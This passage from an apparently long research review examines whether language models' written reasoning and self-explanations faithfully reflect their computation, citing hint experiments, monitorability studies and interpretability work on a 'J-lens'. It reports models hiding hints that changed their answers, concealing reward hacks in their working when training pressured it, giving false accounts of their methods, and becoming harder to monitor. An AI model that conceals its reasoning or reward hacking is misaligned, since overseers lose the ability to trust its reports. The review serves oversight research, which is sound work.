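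Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six settings, it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Cornish and Rogers (2025) found that how often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on whether the hint is right. They gave DeepSeek R1 445 logic puzzles, some with a helpful hint that pointed to the correct solution and some with a harmful one that pointed away from it. R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases and a helpful one in less than 2%. A wrong hint conflicts with the rest of the working, so the model has more reason to discuss it. R1 might also have solved many of these puzzles without a hint, in which case leaving out the helpful hint is a minor omission. But it rechecked its answers less often when it had a helpful hint,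 which suggests that the hint affected its reasoning even where the working did not mention it.

A single figure for how often models mention hints therefore means little unless the kind of hint and the kind of question are also given. Outside researchers also see only a summary of the working from many recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and the latest GPT and Gemini models, so a hint that is missing from the summary may still be in the original.

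### Incomplete working and necessary working

*Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* argues that leaving something out is different from saying something false. A model can often continue its working in more than one way. It could recheck a result or let it stand, or read an ambiguous phrase in one sense or another. A hint can tip several of these choices towards the same answer, and the written steps can still be ones the model uses. On this view, the experiments with hints only slightly reduce the value of reading a model's working, because a nudge may produce some harmful behaviour, but a model would have to write down its planning for a complicated scheme.

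This description seems to fit many multiple-choice questions, where two options each have something in their favour and a hint decides between them. It does not fit the hinted cosine. No series of reasonable choices leads from 23423 to 0.8, and the line presents the result of a division as the value of a cosine. Claude gave a false account of its method there, and mentioning the user's 4 elsewhere in the working would not have corrected it.

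A related defence is that written working should be more informative on tasks that a model can solve only by writing out steps. *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article about the work of Chen and colleagues, points out that their models did not need any working once they had the hint, since they could just repeat it. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains why some tasks do require written steps. A model can take a problem only so far in one step of computation, a limit researchers call its depth. To go further, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in, so anyone who reads the text sees at least the results that the model passed on.

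How much models depend on their working varies. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes experiments in which Anthropic researchers added mistakes to the working or paraphrased it, then let the model answer. The models relied heavily on the content of the working for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Dalton's experiment with Olmo-3 is an example of heavy reliance, since blocking the lines that held a carry often made the answer wrong.

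Other experiments suggest that a model can depend on the written tokens but not on their meaning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI reasoning right for the wrong reasons* (2026) reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct reasoning steps with wrong or irrelevant ones without hurting performance on a formal reasoning task. The researchers also found that a model trained only on correct steps still sometimes wrote invalid ones before reaching a correct solution. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, strings of dots worked in place of readable steps.

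The dots are less damaging to the defence than they may seem. Each one gives the network another position to compute at, and later positions can use the results. But a dot cannot carry a result from the last layer back to the first, as a written "84" can. If a problem needs more dependent steps than the network's layers can perform, dots will not be enough. Kambhampati's results are harder to dismiss, because words can carry information that differs from their ordinary meaning.

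The defence is also limited, because a hard task may force a model to write down the values it needs later without forcing it to say accurately where they came from. Suppose that a problem depends on the cosine of 23423. The model must write some value to use in the next line, but it can guess that value and claim to have used a calculator. The explanation is then false even though the answer depends on the written step.

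### Reasoning that models do not write down

Whether a task forces a model to write out its steps also depends on how much the model can do without writing, and that amount is growing. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that most of the models it covered were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. Monitorability means how well an observer can tell important things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. It is a looser standard than faithfulness, because working can reveal a harmful plan even if it describes the arithmetic wrongly.

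A year later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) measured monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model solves problems without written working and how well it can control what its working contains. Higher scores on either are a bad sign for anyone who relies on the working.

Ability without written working improved as the base model's *perplexity* fell. A base model is a language model after its first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ it is

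$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lowering this number is the main aim of the first stage of training, so the same progress that makes models better in general also lets them do more in their forward passes. Some changes of architecture had a similar effect.

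draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all leading laboratories to publish theirs. The post also discusses GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that press reports describe as a looped transformer. Such a network sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. It can therefore carry out a longer chain of steps without writing any of them, which weakens the argument from depth directly. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's own system card for the model, in which the company says it takes "very seriously the decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability".

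A separate problem is a model's control over what it writes in its working, which OpenAI found can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. Training can also change the working without the model being told to change it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small run that was not part of any production model, the training process could see the model's working and so put pressure on it. The researchers counted reward hacks, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned in its working rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. Over the same period, signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in its working fell by 61%. In a comparable run where the training process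 could not see the working, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate.

The Google result resembles that of Marks and colleagues, who trained a model with a hidden goal not to mention its biases. In the Google experiment, however, the omissions appeared in the working and not only in replies to questions. Although it is only one small experiment, it is better controlled than most of the hint experiments, because the second run shows that the pressure on the working caused the omissions.

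OpenAI calls both of its measures imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps, and a model that can disguise its working may have no tendency to do so. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, has nevertheless seen the same trends. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some properties that oversight depends on are weakening faster than they had expected. Written working will probably remain useful for tasks at the limit of what a model can do, but that limit is moving. A 2026 model may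 be able to silently solve a problem that a 2025 model had to work through in writing, and it could then write whatever looks like a solution.

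## Why training on text produces reconstructed accounts

A model's training makes some explanations of an answer much more likely than others, even when the model wrote nothing down before answering. Discussing 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. Their suggestion extends to any task that a network performs differently from the people who wrote its training text.

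### The argument from next-token training

Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Training adjusts a network's weights so that it better predicts the next token of the training text. If the text reads "36+59=95", a circuit that carries the 1 and a circuit that combines an estimate of the sum with its last digit are equally good, as long as both produce 95.

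The model learns from the same text how to give accounts, because the text contains many explanations of how somebody did something. People wrote most of these explanations, usually about their own methods or ones they had learned at school. A model that predicts explanations of addition well has learned how people describe it.

Both kinds of learning lower a single quantity, the loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity:

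$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The loss depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens that actually come next, and it contains no term that compares an explanation with the computation it describes. Where the network's method differs from people's, the likeliest account is therefore the human one.

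A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that 95% of the people in the training text who explain a two-digit sum write that they carried, and 5% write that they estimated the total and then fixed the last digit. Suppose also that each account is a single token, and that the model gives the carrying account a probability of $q$. Its average loss on these passages is

$$L(q) = -0.95 \ln q - 0.05 \ln(1-q),$$

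which is lowest at $q = 0.95$, where it is about 0.20. Now take a model that adds by estimating and gives the true account 95% of the time. Its $q$ is 0.05 and its loss is about 2.85, so training would push it towards the carrying account. A model that really carried would end up at the same $q$, because nothing in $L(q)$ depends on how the model adds. Its account would usually be true, but only because it happened to add as most people do. The estimating model would also give a true account about once in twenty replies, by the same kind of luck.

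### What preference training adds

Developers then train assistants further on human preferences. Raters compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. With the standard penalty, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

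where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of reply $y$ before this training, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that raters find the carrying account clearer, so that its reward is one point higher, and that $\beta$ is 1. The odds in its favour then rise from 19 to 1 to about 52 to 1, which is a probability of 98%.

A rater can check that 6 + 9 is 15 and that the explanation is easy to follow, but neither the rater nor the reward model can detect whether the network carried the 1. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise says that a reward model that scores only the written steps cannot distinguish real reasoning from a justification made up afterwards.

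*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct algebra problems with a "math book" that included each problem's solution, and told it not to use the solutions. To test whether it used them anyway, they replaced that solution with one to an unrelated problem. When the most likely token was selected at every step, accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher with the matching solution in the prompt than with the unrelated one. The share of responses that acknowledged the book differed by only 1.6 points between the two conditions.

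Ferreira and colleagues then let a reward model choose the best of 16 responses. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, and acknowledgements fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy without the forbidden solution rose too, and the gap between the two conditions shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0, so most of the gain did not come from using that solution. On this task, the reward model mainly reduced acknowledgements that were already rare. A second task gives clearer support. The model was told to avoid stereotypes and had to choose a pronoun for a person in a sentence that mentioned a profession. Selection by the reward model increased the profession's effect on the answer from 7.6 points to 20.9, while acknowledgements rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

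Training the model on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses had a similar effect. In seven of eight comparisons, the forbidden cue's influence on the answers increased, while its influence on acknowledgements increased less or decreased. Ferreira and colleagues also gave the reward model information about whether the answer changed when they removed the cue. This reduced misleading explanations, which suggests that they arose partly because the reward model lacked information about the mechanism.

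In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), the researchers had no access to developers' reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to score pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses. GPT-4o preferred the unfaithful response in 63% to 71% of cases, depending on which model had written the pair.

These experiments measured the reasoning that models write out while working on an answer, mostly in situations where admitting the influence looks bad. There is little evidence that preference training lowers the faithfulness of after-the-fact accounts when there is nothing embarrassing to admit, as with estimating a sum. The argument that it does rests mainly on what raters can see.

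### How well the premises hold

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) write in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, and give this as a reason to doubt self-explanations. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because attention lets later tokens draw on activations at earlier positions. The argument from training needs only the weaker claim that the loss does not reward the model for using this access in its explanations. If models had no access, training them to report on their computations would be useless, but *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports some success with it.

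Some evidence suggests that models learn their accounts from people. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included the claim that Gemini had "read the poem aloud several times". A model cannot do this, but poets often do, which suggests that the account came from human writing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the description mimicked human reports. A better test would keep the mechanism the same and vary the explanations. Researchers could train two copies of a network on the same sums, add explanations by carrying to one copy's training text and explanations by estimation to the other's, and check whether each copy's accounts match the explanations in its training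 text.

The loss has no term for self-knowledge, but training can still encourage it. The loss has no term for grammar either, and models learn grammar because it helps them predict text. They would learn about themselves for the same reason if it helped. Uncertainty is the clearest case. Giving the right token a probability of only 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, compared with 0.69 for giving it 50%, so a network does better if it registers how sure it should be. This may be one reason for a finding by Kadavath and colleagues, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites, that larger models judge the correctness of their own answers fairly well.

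Knowing how it adds would help a network predict human explanations much less than knowing how people add. The next words of an explanation depend on the writer's method, and the network's own method helps predict them only if the two methods are similar. Reinforcement learning might change this somewhat. A reasoning model that could tell which of its steps were guesses would know which ones to recheck, and would get more answers right. But this training would reward the model for knowing how reliable a step was, which it could know without being able to describe how it computed the step.

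Finally, the network sometimes uses the same method a person would. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before it answered, although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of a competing diagnosis. So the explanation correctly named an intermediate step. But a medical student would have given the same explanation, and the model could have produced it without any information about its own activations.

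### People reconstruct their reasons too

Lindsey remarked to Scientific American that people may not know how they do arithmetic in their heads either. Psychologists have debated the general question since 1977, when Nisbett and Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They proposed that people explain their own behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause such behaviour, using theories shared across their culture, and rarely consult a memory of the process.

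In their best-known study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

An experiment by Maier from 1931, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss, shows that even people who give the correct reason for what they did may be guessing. Subjects had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once. After Maier casually set one cord swinging, subjects typically found the solution within 45 seconds, which was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When he questioned them persistently, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint. But some subjects had first seen a weight twirling on a cord, a hint that Maier had shown to be useless. All of these subjects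 said that the useless hint had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

Nisbett and Bellows compared people's reports about themselves with outsiders' guesses. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and would later meet the reader. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how much each fact had influenced each rating. Because every fact appeared in some files and not in others, the researchers could calculate its actual effect. A separate group of observers never saw a file and only answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew the person was attractive.

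The table gives the correlations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The readers were right only about intelligence, where everyone knows that academic credentials should count and spilled coffee should not. The observers' guesses about intelligence were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter criterion for awareness, requiring a person's report to be more accurate than an observer's when the observer has only a general description of the situation. They expected people to be right wherever their culture or profession teaches explicit rules, as it does for car mechanics and university admissions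 officers. The explanation about preeclampsia fits this pattern, since doctors learn which symptoms belong to which disease.

Critics have challenged both the experiments and the criterion. An early reanalysis of the job-applicant study, using different statistical tests, concluded that the readers did have some access to their mental processes. The correlations rest on only five facts, and they compare group averages, so they would miss a reader who knew that credentials mattered more to her than to most readers. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that subjects may have responded to what they thought the experimenters wanted. They also argued that agreement between subjects and observers is ambiguous. In the row for intelligence, for example, the readers may have relied on the same common knowledge as the observers, or they may have had real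 access to a process that outsiders could easily guess.

More recent work suggests that people know a fair amount about how they make some choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose between options with several attributes and inferred from the choices how much weight each person gave each attribute. The average correlation between these weights and the ones people reported ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, parents chose between schools, and the corresponding average correlation was only 0.40. By Nisbett and Wilson's criterion, even the higher figures would be evidence of access only if observers estimated the weights less accurately.

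*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different objection, that sceptics confuse a decision process with its causes. A shopper may correctly describe how she compared the weave of the stockings without knowing that their position influenced her. Similarly, a model's account could be correct even if it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer, as long as the steps it describes took place. This does not defend Claude's account of carrying, which describes steps that did not take place.

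### Another model as the observer

For language models, Nisbett and Wilson's criterion becomes a comparison with a second model that sees the same transcript. If the second model explains the first model's answer equally well, the first model's account is no evidence of privileged access, however accurate it is. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the first model lacked access, for the reason Adair and Spinner gave. The second model must also be about as capable as the first, since a weaker one would make the first model's ordinary inference look like privileged access.

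*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) builds this comparison into its definition of introspection. A process counts only if it gives a model information about its internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The paper gives the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then report a fever correctly, but so can anyone else who looks at the thermometer.

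### Can a model tell its own sampling temperature?

Song and colleagues were responding to a weaker definition by Comșa and Shanahan, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Comșa and Shanahan counted the elephant poem as a failure because nothing suggested such a causal link, and offered reports of sampling temperature as a success.

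If the network gives token $i$ a score $z_i$, the probability of choosing it at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With two candidate tokens whose scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and 79% at 1.5. The network computes the scores before the temperature is applied, so the temperature can affect later activations only through the tokens that are sampled.

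Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "HIGH". The temperature influenced the sentence, which influenced the report, so the report was grounded. But the sentence was the only link they identified between the temperature and the report, and anyone can read it. They presented these as examples and did not measure how often the model was right.

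Song and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash could report if their own sampling temperature was high or low. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*), with three runs at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Three of the four also answered "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models were evidently judging the style of the sentence, which the prompt had largely determined.

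In a second study, Song and colleagues used the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They compared the judgment of the model that wrote each sentence with judgments by the same model in a new conversation and by the other three models. The judges were given the sentence and the kind of sentence requested. The model that wrote the sentence did no better than the other models, and accuracy was no better than chance throughout.

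The model that wrote the sentence could in principle have had an advantage, because its activations contain information about which tokens it had assigned high probability. A series of unlikely choices would suggest a high temperature, and an outsider would have to estimate those probabilities. There is no sign in the results that the models used this information, but every model failed the test, which makes it a poor comparison, and one short sentence contains little evidence of temperature. The study is stronger evidence against the earlier examples than against privileged access in general. It suggests, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) also concludes, that a correct report may rest on surface cues available to anyone.

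### Other comparisons with an observer

A simple classifier can sometimes predict labels based on a model's activations as well as the model itself can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's own activations, showed the model some labelled sentences, and asked it to predict the labels of others. Small classifiers trained on the numbers that represent the words before the network's first layer processes them did as well as the model or better, so the model's success may not show knowledge of its own activations. When Singh and colleagues sorted the sentences by an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

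They found the same when they tested whether models can report how strongly they favour a fact learned in training over a false claim in the prompt. On one of two measures, Gemma 3 27B chose the correct label out of three in 48% of cases. A classifier that was given only two names from the question, such as France and Rome, was correct in 57%.

Singh and colleagues add that outperforming the observer would not be enough for introspection in a strong sense. A model that labels the mood of a review uses its activations, but nobody would say it is reporting on those activations. The researchers want evidence that a model represents something about its own states, such as that an answer was a guess.

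Other comparisons favour the model. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even though the others had trained on records of that behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan note that this effect was small and limited to short tasks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations more directly by measuring how much a model's explanation of one answer helps a predictor anticipate the model's other behaviour. In every family, the model's own explanations helped more than those of a model from a different family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

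This is good evidence that such explanations contain information that outsiders lack, but the information need not come from the computation that produced the answer. A model that tends to overestimate a drug's danger may mention that danger in its explanation because the same tendency affects everything it writes about the drug. The explanation would then help predict the model's answers to similar questions, but it could still be wrong about the steps behind this one. Similarly, someone who adds by estimating but says "I carried" may reveal how they were taught to add.

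### Ratings that follow a tool's description

Researchers can also look for reconstruction without an observer by changing what a model would expect to be true of itself while keeping its situation the same. Szeider (2026) did this in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. With each tool call, they had to describe their current state and rate it from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

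In half of the 80 main runs, the models could also call a tool that supposedly cleared "accumulated state" and returned them to a neutral baseline, but it only sent back a message that the reset was complete. In the other half, they had a tool for checking the system's status. No run succeeded at the task.

The distress rating fell by an average of 1.17 points between a use of the reset tool and the next call. The fall was 0.38 for GPT-5.1, which had already reported little distress, and between 1.38 and 1.52 for the others. After a status check, the average fall ranged from 0 to 0.57. In further runs, Szeider kept the reset tool's description but made its reply more neutral, and the ratings still fell by 1.29 points. Gemini and Grok still showed the effect when instructed to ignore such language and report only on progress, while Claude Opus 4.5, given the same instruction, never used the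 tool.

Models chose when to use the tools, so some of the fall may have occurred because they reset when their ratings were highest. The status checks only partly control for this, because models may have made them at other times, and Claude made only ten. Still, the description had a clear effect, as expected from the argument about training. People in stories and manuals feel better after a rest or a fresh start, and anyone who read the tool's description could guess whether the rating would rise or fall.

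The experiment measured ratings of a state, not accounts of a computation, so it supports the argument only indirectly. Szeider also points out that the ratings might be accurate. Patients who take a sugar pill often report less pain because they do feel less, and the description of the tool may likewise have changed something in the network that the rating reflected. Either way, the rating is a poor guide to how the task is going. To test whether the rating reflects anything inside the model, researchers would have to find a representation of strain in the activations and check whether that representation weakens when the rating falls.

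## Which internal representations can be put into words

Researchers can test whether a report is grounded by changing the internal state behind it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues did this for a wide range of concepts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. They found that the representations a model can put into words make up a small part of its activations. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer and more capable model than the one in the addition study.

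### The Jacobian lens

A representation of a spider should make a model more likely to write "spider", perhaps not in the next token but at some later point where the word fits. Gurnee and colleagues used this idea to build a tool for reading activations, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. This one records how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer and position would change the stream at the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. The researchers averaged these tables over the positions in a thousand texts:

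$$J_\ell = \Big\langle \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \Big\rangle_{s \ge t}.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $z_s$ is the stream at the final layer and position $s$, and the angle brackets stand for the average. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and pass the result to the model's own output step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

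The function norm rescales the vector, and the matrix $W_U$ and softmax turn it into a probability for every token. The tokens ranked highest are those that the activation, on average, makes the model most likely to output now or later.

Averaging over many texts separates what a representation stands for from what it leads to in one text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small push along some direction is tested in 100 texts. It raises the score of "spider" by 1 point in 50 of them, and the score of "eight" by 3 points in only the two that ask about legs. The average increase is 0.5 for "spider" and 0.06 for "eight", so "spider" ranks first. In a text about legs alone, "eight" would rank first.

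Two older tools, the logit lens and the tuned lens, produce similar lists. The logit lens applies the output step directly to an intermediate layer. Its lists become unreadable in earlier layers, where the model represents things differently. Researchers train the tuned lens to predict the model's output from each layer, so it tends to show the answer instead of the steps that lead to it.

At each layer, the J-lens gives every token its own direction in the activations. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some mixture of these directions can usually reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as everything a model can represent by adding positive amounts of only a few lens directions, usually no more than 25. They chose 25 because about that many directions were typically active at once. Beyond that number, adding another lens direction improved the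 match to the activation no more than adding a random one did. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

The lists were mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they showed little except the next token. The interesting content lay between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Even there, 25 active directions represented fewer than 25 ideas. For example, when the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any time.

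### Naming a thought

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they replaced the soccer component of the activations with an equally large one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this with editing a scoreboard. If the J-space had only recorded a choice made elsewhere, the edit would not have changed the answer.

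This result partly follows from the method, because the researchers chose the lens directions for their effect on what the model says. They therefore also built representations of concepts without the lens, by recording the activations after prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each representation into a J-space part, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder.

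The researchers repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same size. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part, 5% with the remainder, and 88% with pure lens directions. Even the remainder's small effect depended on the J-space, since it disappeared when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values. Most of the model's representation of a concept therefore had almost no influence on whether the model could name it.

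### Steps in silent reasoning

The lens also picked up concepts that the model used without saying them. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens at intermediate layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, the answer became "6". They tried such swaps on 50 prompts that required an unspoken step of this kind. The answer matching the new concept became the most likely one in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

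Swapping the unspoken concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against another explanation for why the swap worked, which is that the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8", so replacing it also pushes the answer directly towards "6". If that were the reason, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same layers.

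Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a related possibility in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general direction for French things with one for capitals, and never represent France as a separate step. Nanda thinks the difference in layers is evidence against this. However, when his team repeated the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some prompts. The replication supported the core claims, but the simpler explanation could still be right for those prompts.

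In arithmetic, the lens shows a longer chain of steps. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. At the last token of the prompt, 21 first ranked first in the lens about 71% of the way through the network, followed by 42 at about 79% and 49 in the final layers. When the researchers changed one of these values in the activations, the answer changed only if the edit was near the depth where the lens had shown that value.

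They then swapped individual steps in Sonnet 4.5. Putting 63 in the place of 42 produced 70, and putting 63 in the place of 21 produced 133, as one would expect from

$$63 + 7 = 70, \qquad 63 \times 2 + 7 = 133.$$

Later layers evidently calculated with whatever value they received. The lens also showed the word "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" gave $21 \times 3 + 7 = 70$. So the J-space can contain an operation as well as a number.

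In the first addition, by contrast, swapping 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect on the answer, although the model had 21 in its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this addition took place outside the J-space.

### One fact, several tasks

The most informative experiments tested whether a fact must be in a model's J-space for the model to use it. In one, Sonnet 4.5 read short passages whose language was obvious but never named. It then had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through.

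The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced Spanish with French in the J-space at the tokens of the question. The model then identified the passage as French. Its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo for a famous author in that language, from "Hola" to "Bonjour" for the word for "hello", and from the peseta to the franc for the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish text. The results were much the same for all eight passages they tried.

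"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks. The swap shows that this representation did not control the language of the text, though an auditor who saw "Spanish" in the lens while the model was writing Spanish could easily conclude that it did. Gurnee and colleagues tested the tasks separately, but their results suggest that after the swap a model could write Spanish while telling its user that the text was French.

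Line breaks show the same separation in another way, because the relevant fact entered the J-space only when the model needed it to answer a question. To continue a text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains. Sonnet 4.5 broke lines at roughly the right column, but no number appeared among the top three lens tokens anywhere in the prompt. Swapping every number in the forties for its counterpart in the sixties did not move the line break.

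The researchers then asked how many characters a line had. Numbers now appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and the model answered "46". After the same exchange it answered "65", one less than the exact counterpart. In a third version, the model had to give only the first letter of the count. It answered "F" before the exchange and "S", the first letter of any number in the sixties, after it. Numbers appeared at even more positions in this version, although the model never wrote one. Across eleven passages, the exchange changed the answers to both questions accordingly, but not the line breaks.

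| Task | Fact in the J-space? | Did swapping it change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of a passage | Yes | Yes |
| Name an author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Hardly |
| Notice a switch of language | Yes | Hardly |
| Report the length of a line | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of the length | Yes | Yes |
| Break the line in the right place | Almost never | No |

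The unchanged line breaks show that the model uses a count in some form that the lens directions for numbers do not capture. The same pattern appeared in other tasks. When the model had to predict the next word of a passage, it chose an adjective where the grammar required one, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When it had to name the next word's part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared in the lens while it was still reading the same passage.

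A label can also appear without the property it names. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" became much more prominent in the lens, but a probe for Python code with its J-space part removed was hardly affected. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated a similar probe for tense, while "past" ranked low in the lens. If reports follow the label, a model could misreport a property that it represents correctly elsewhere.

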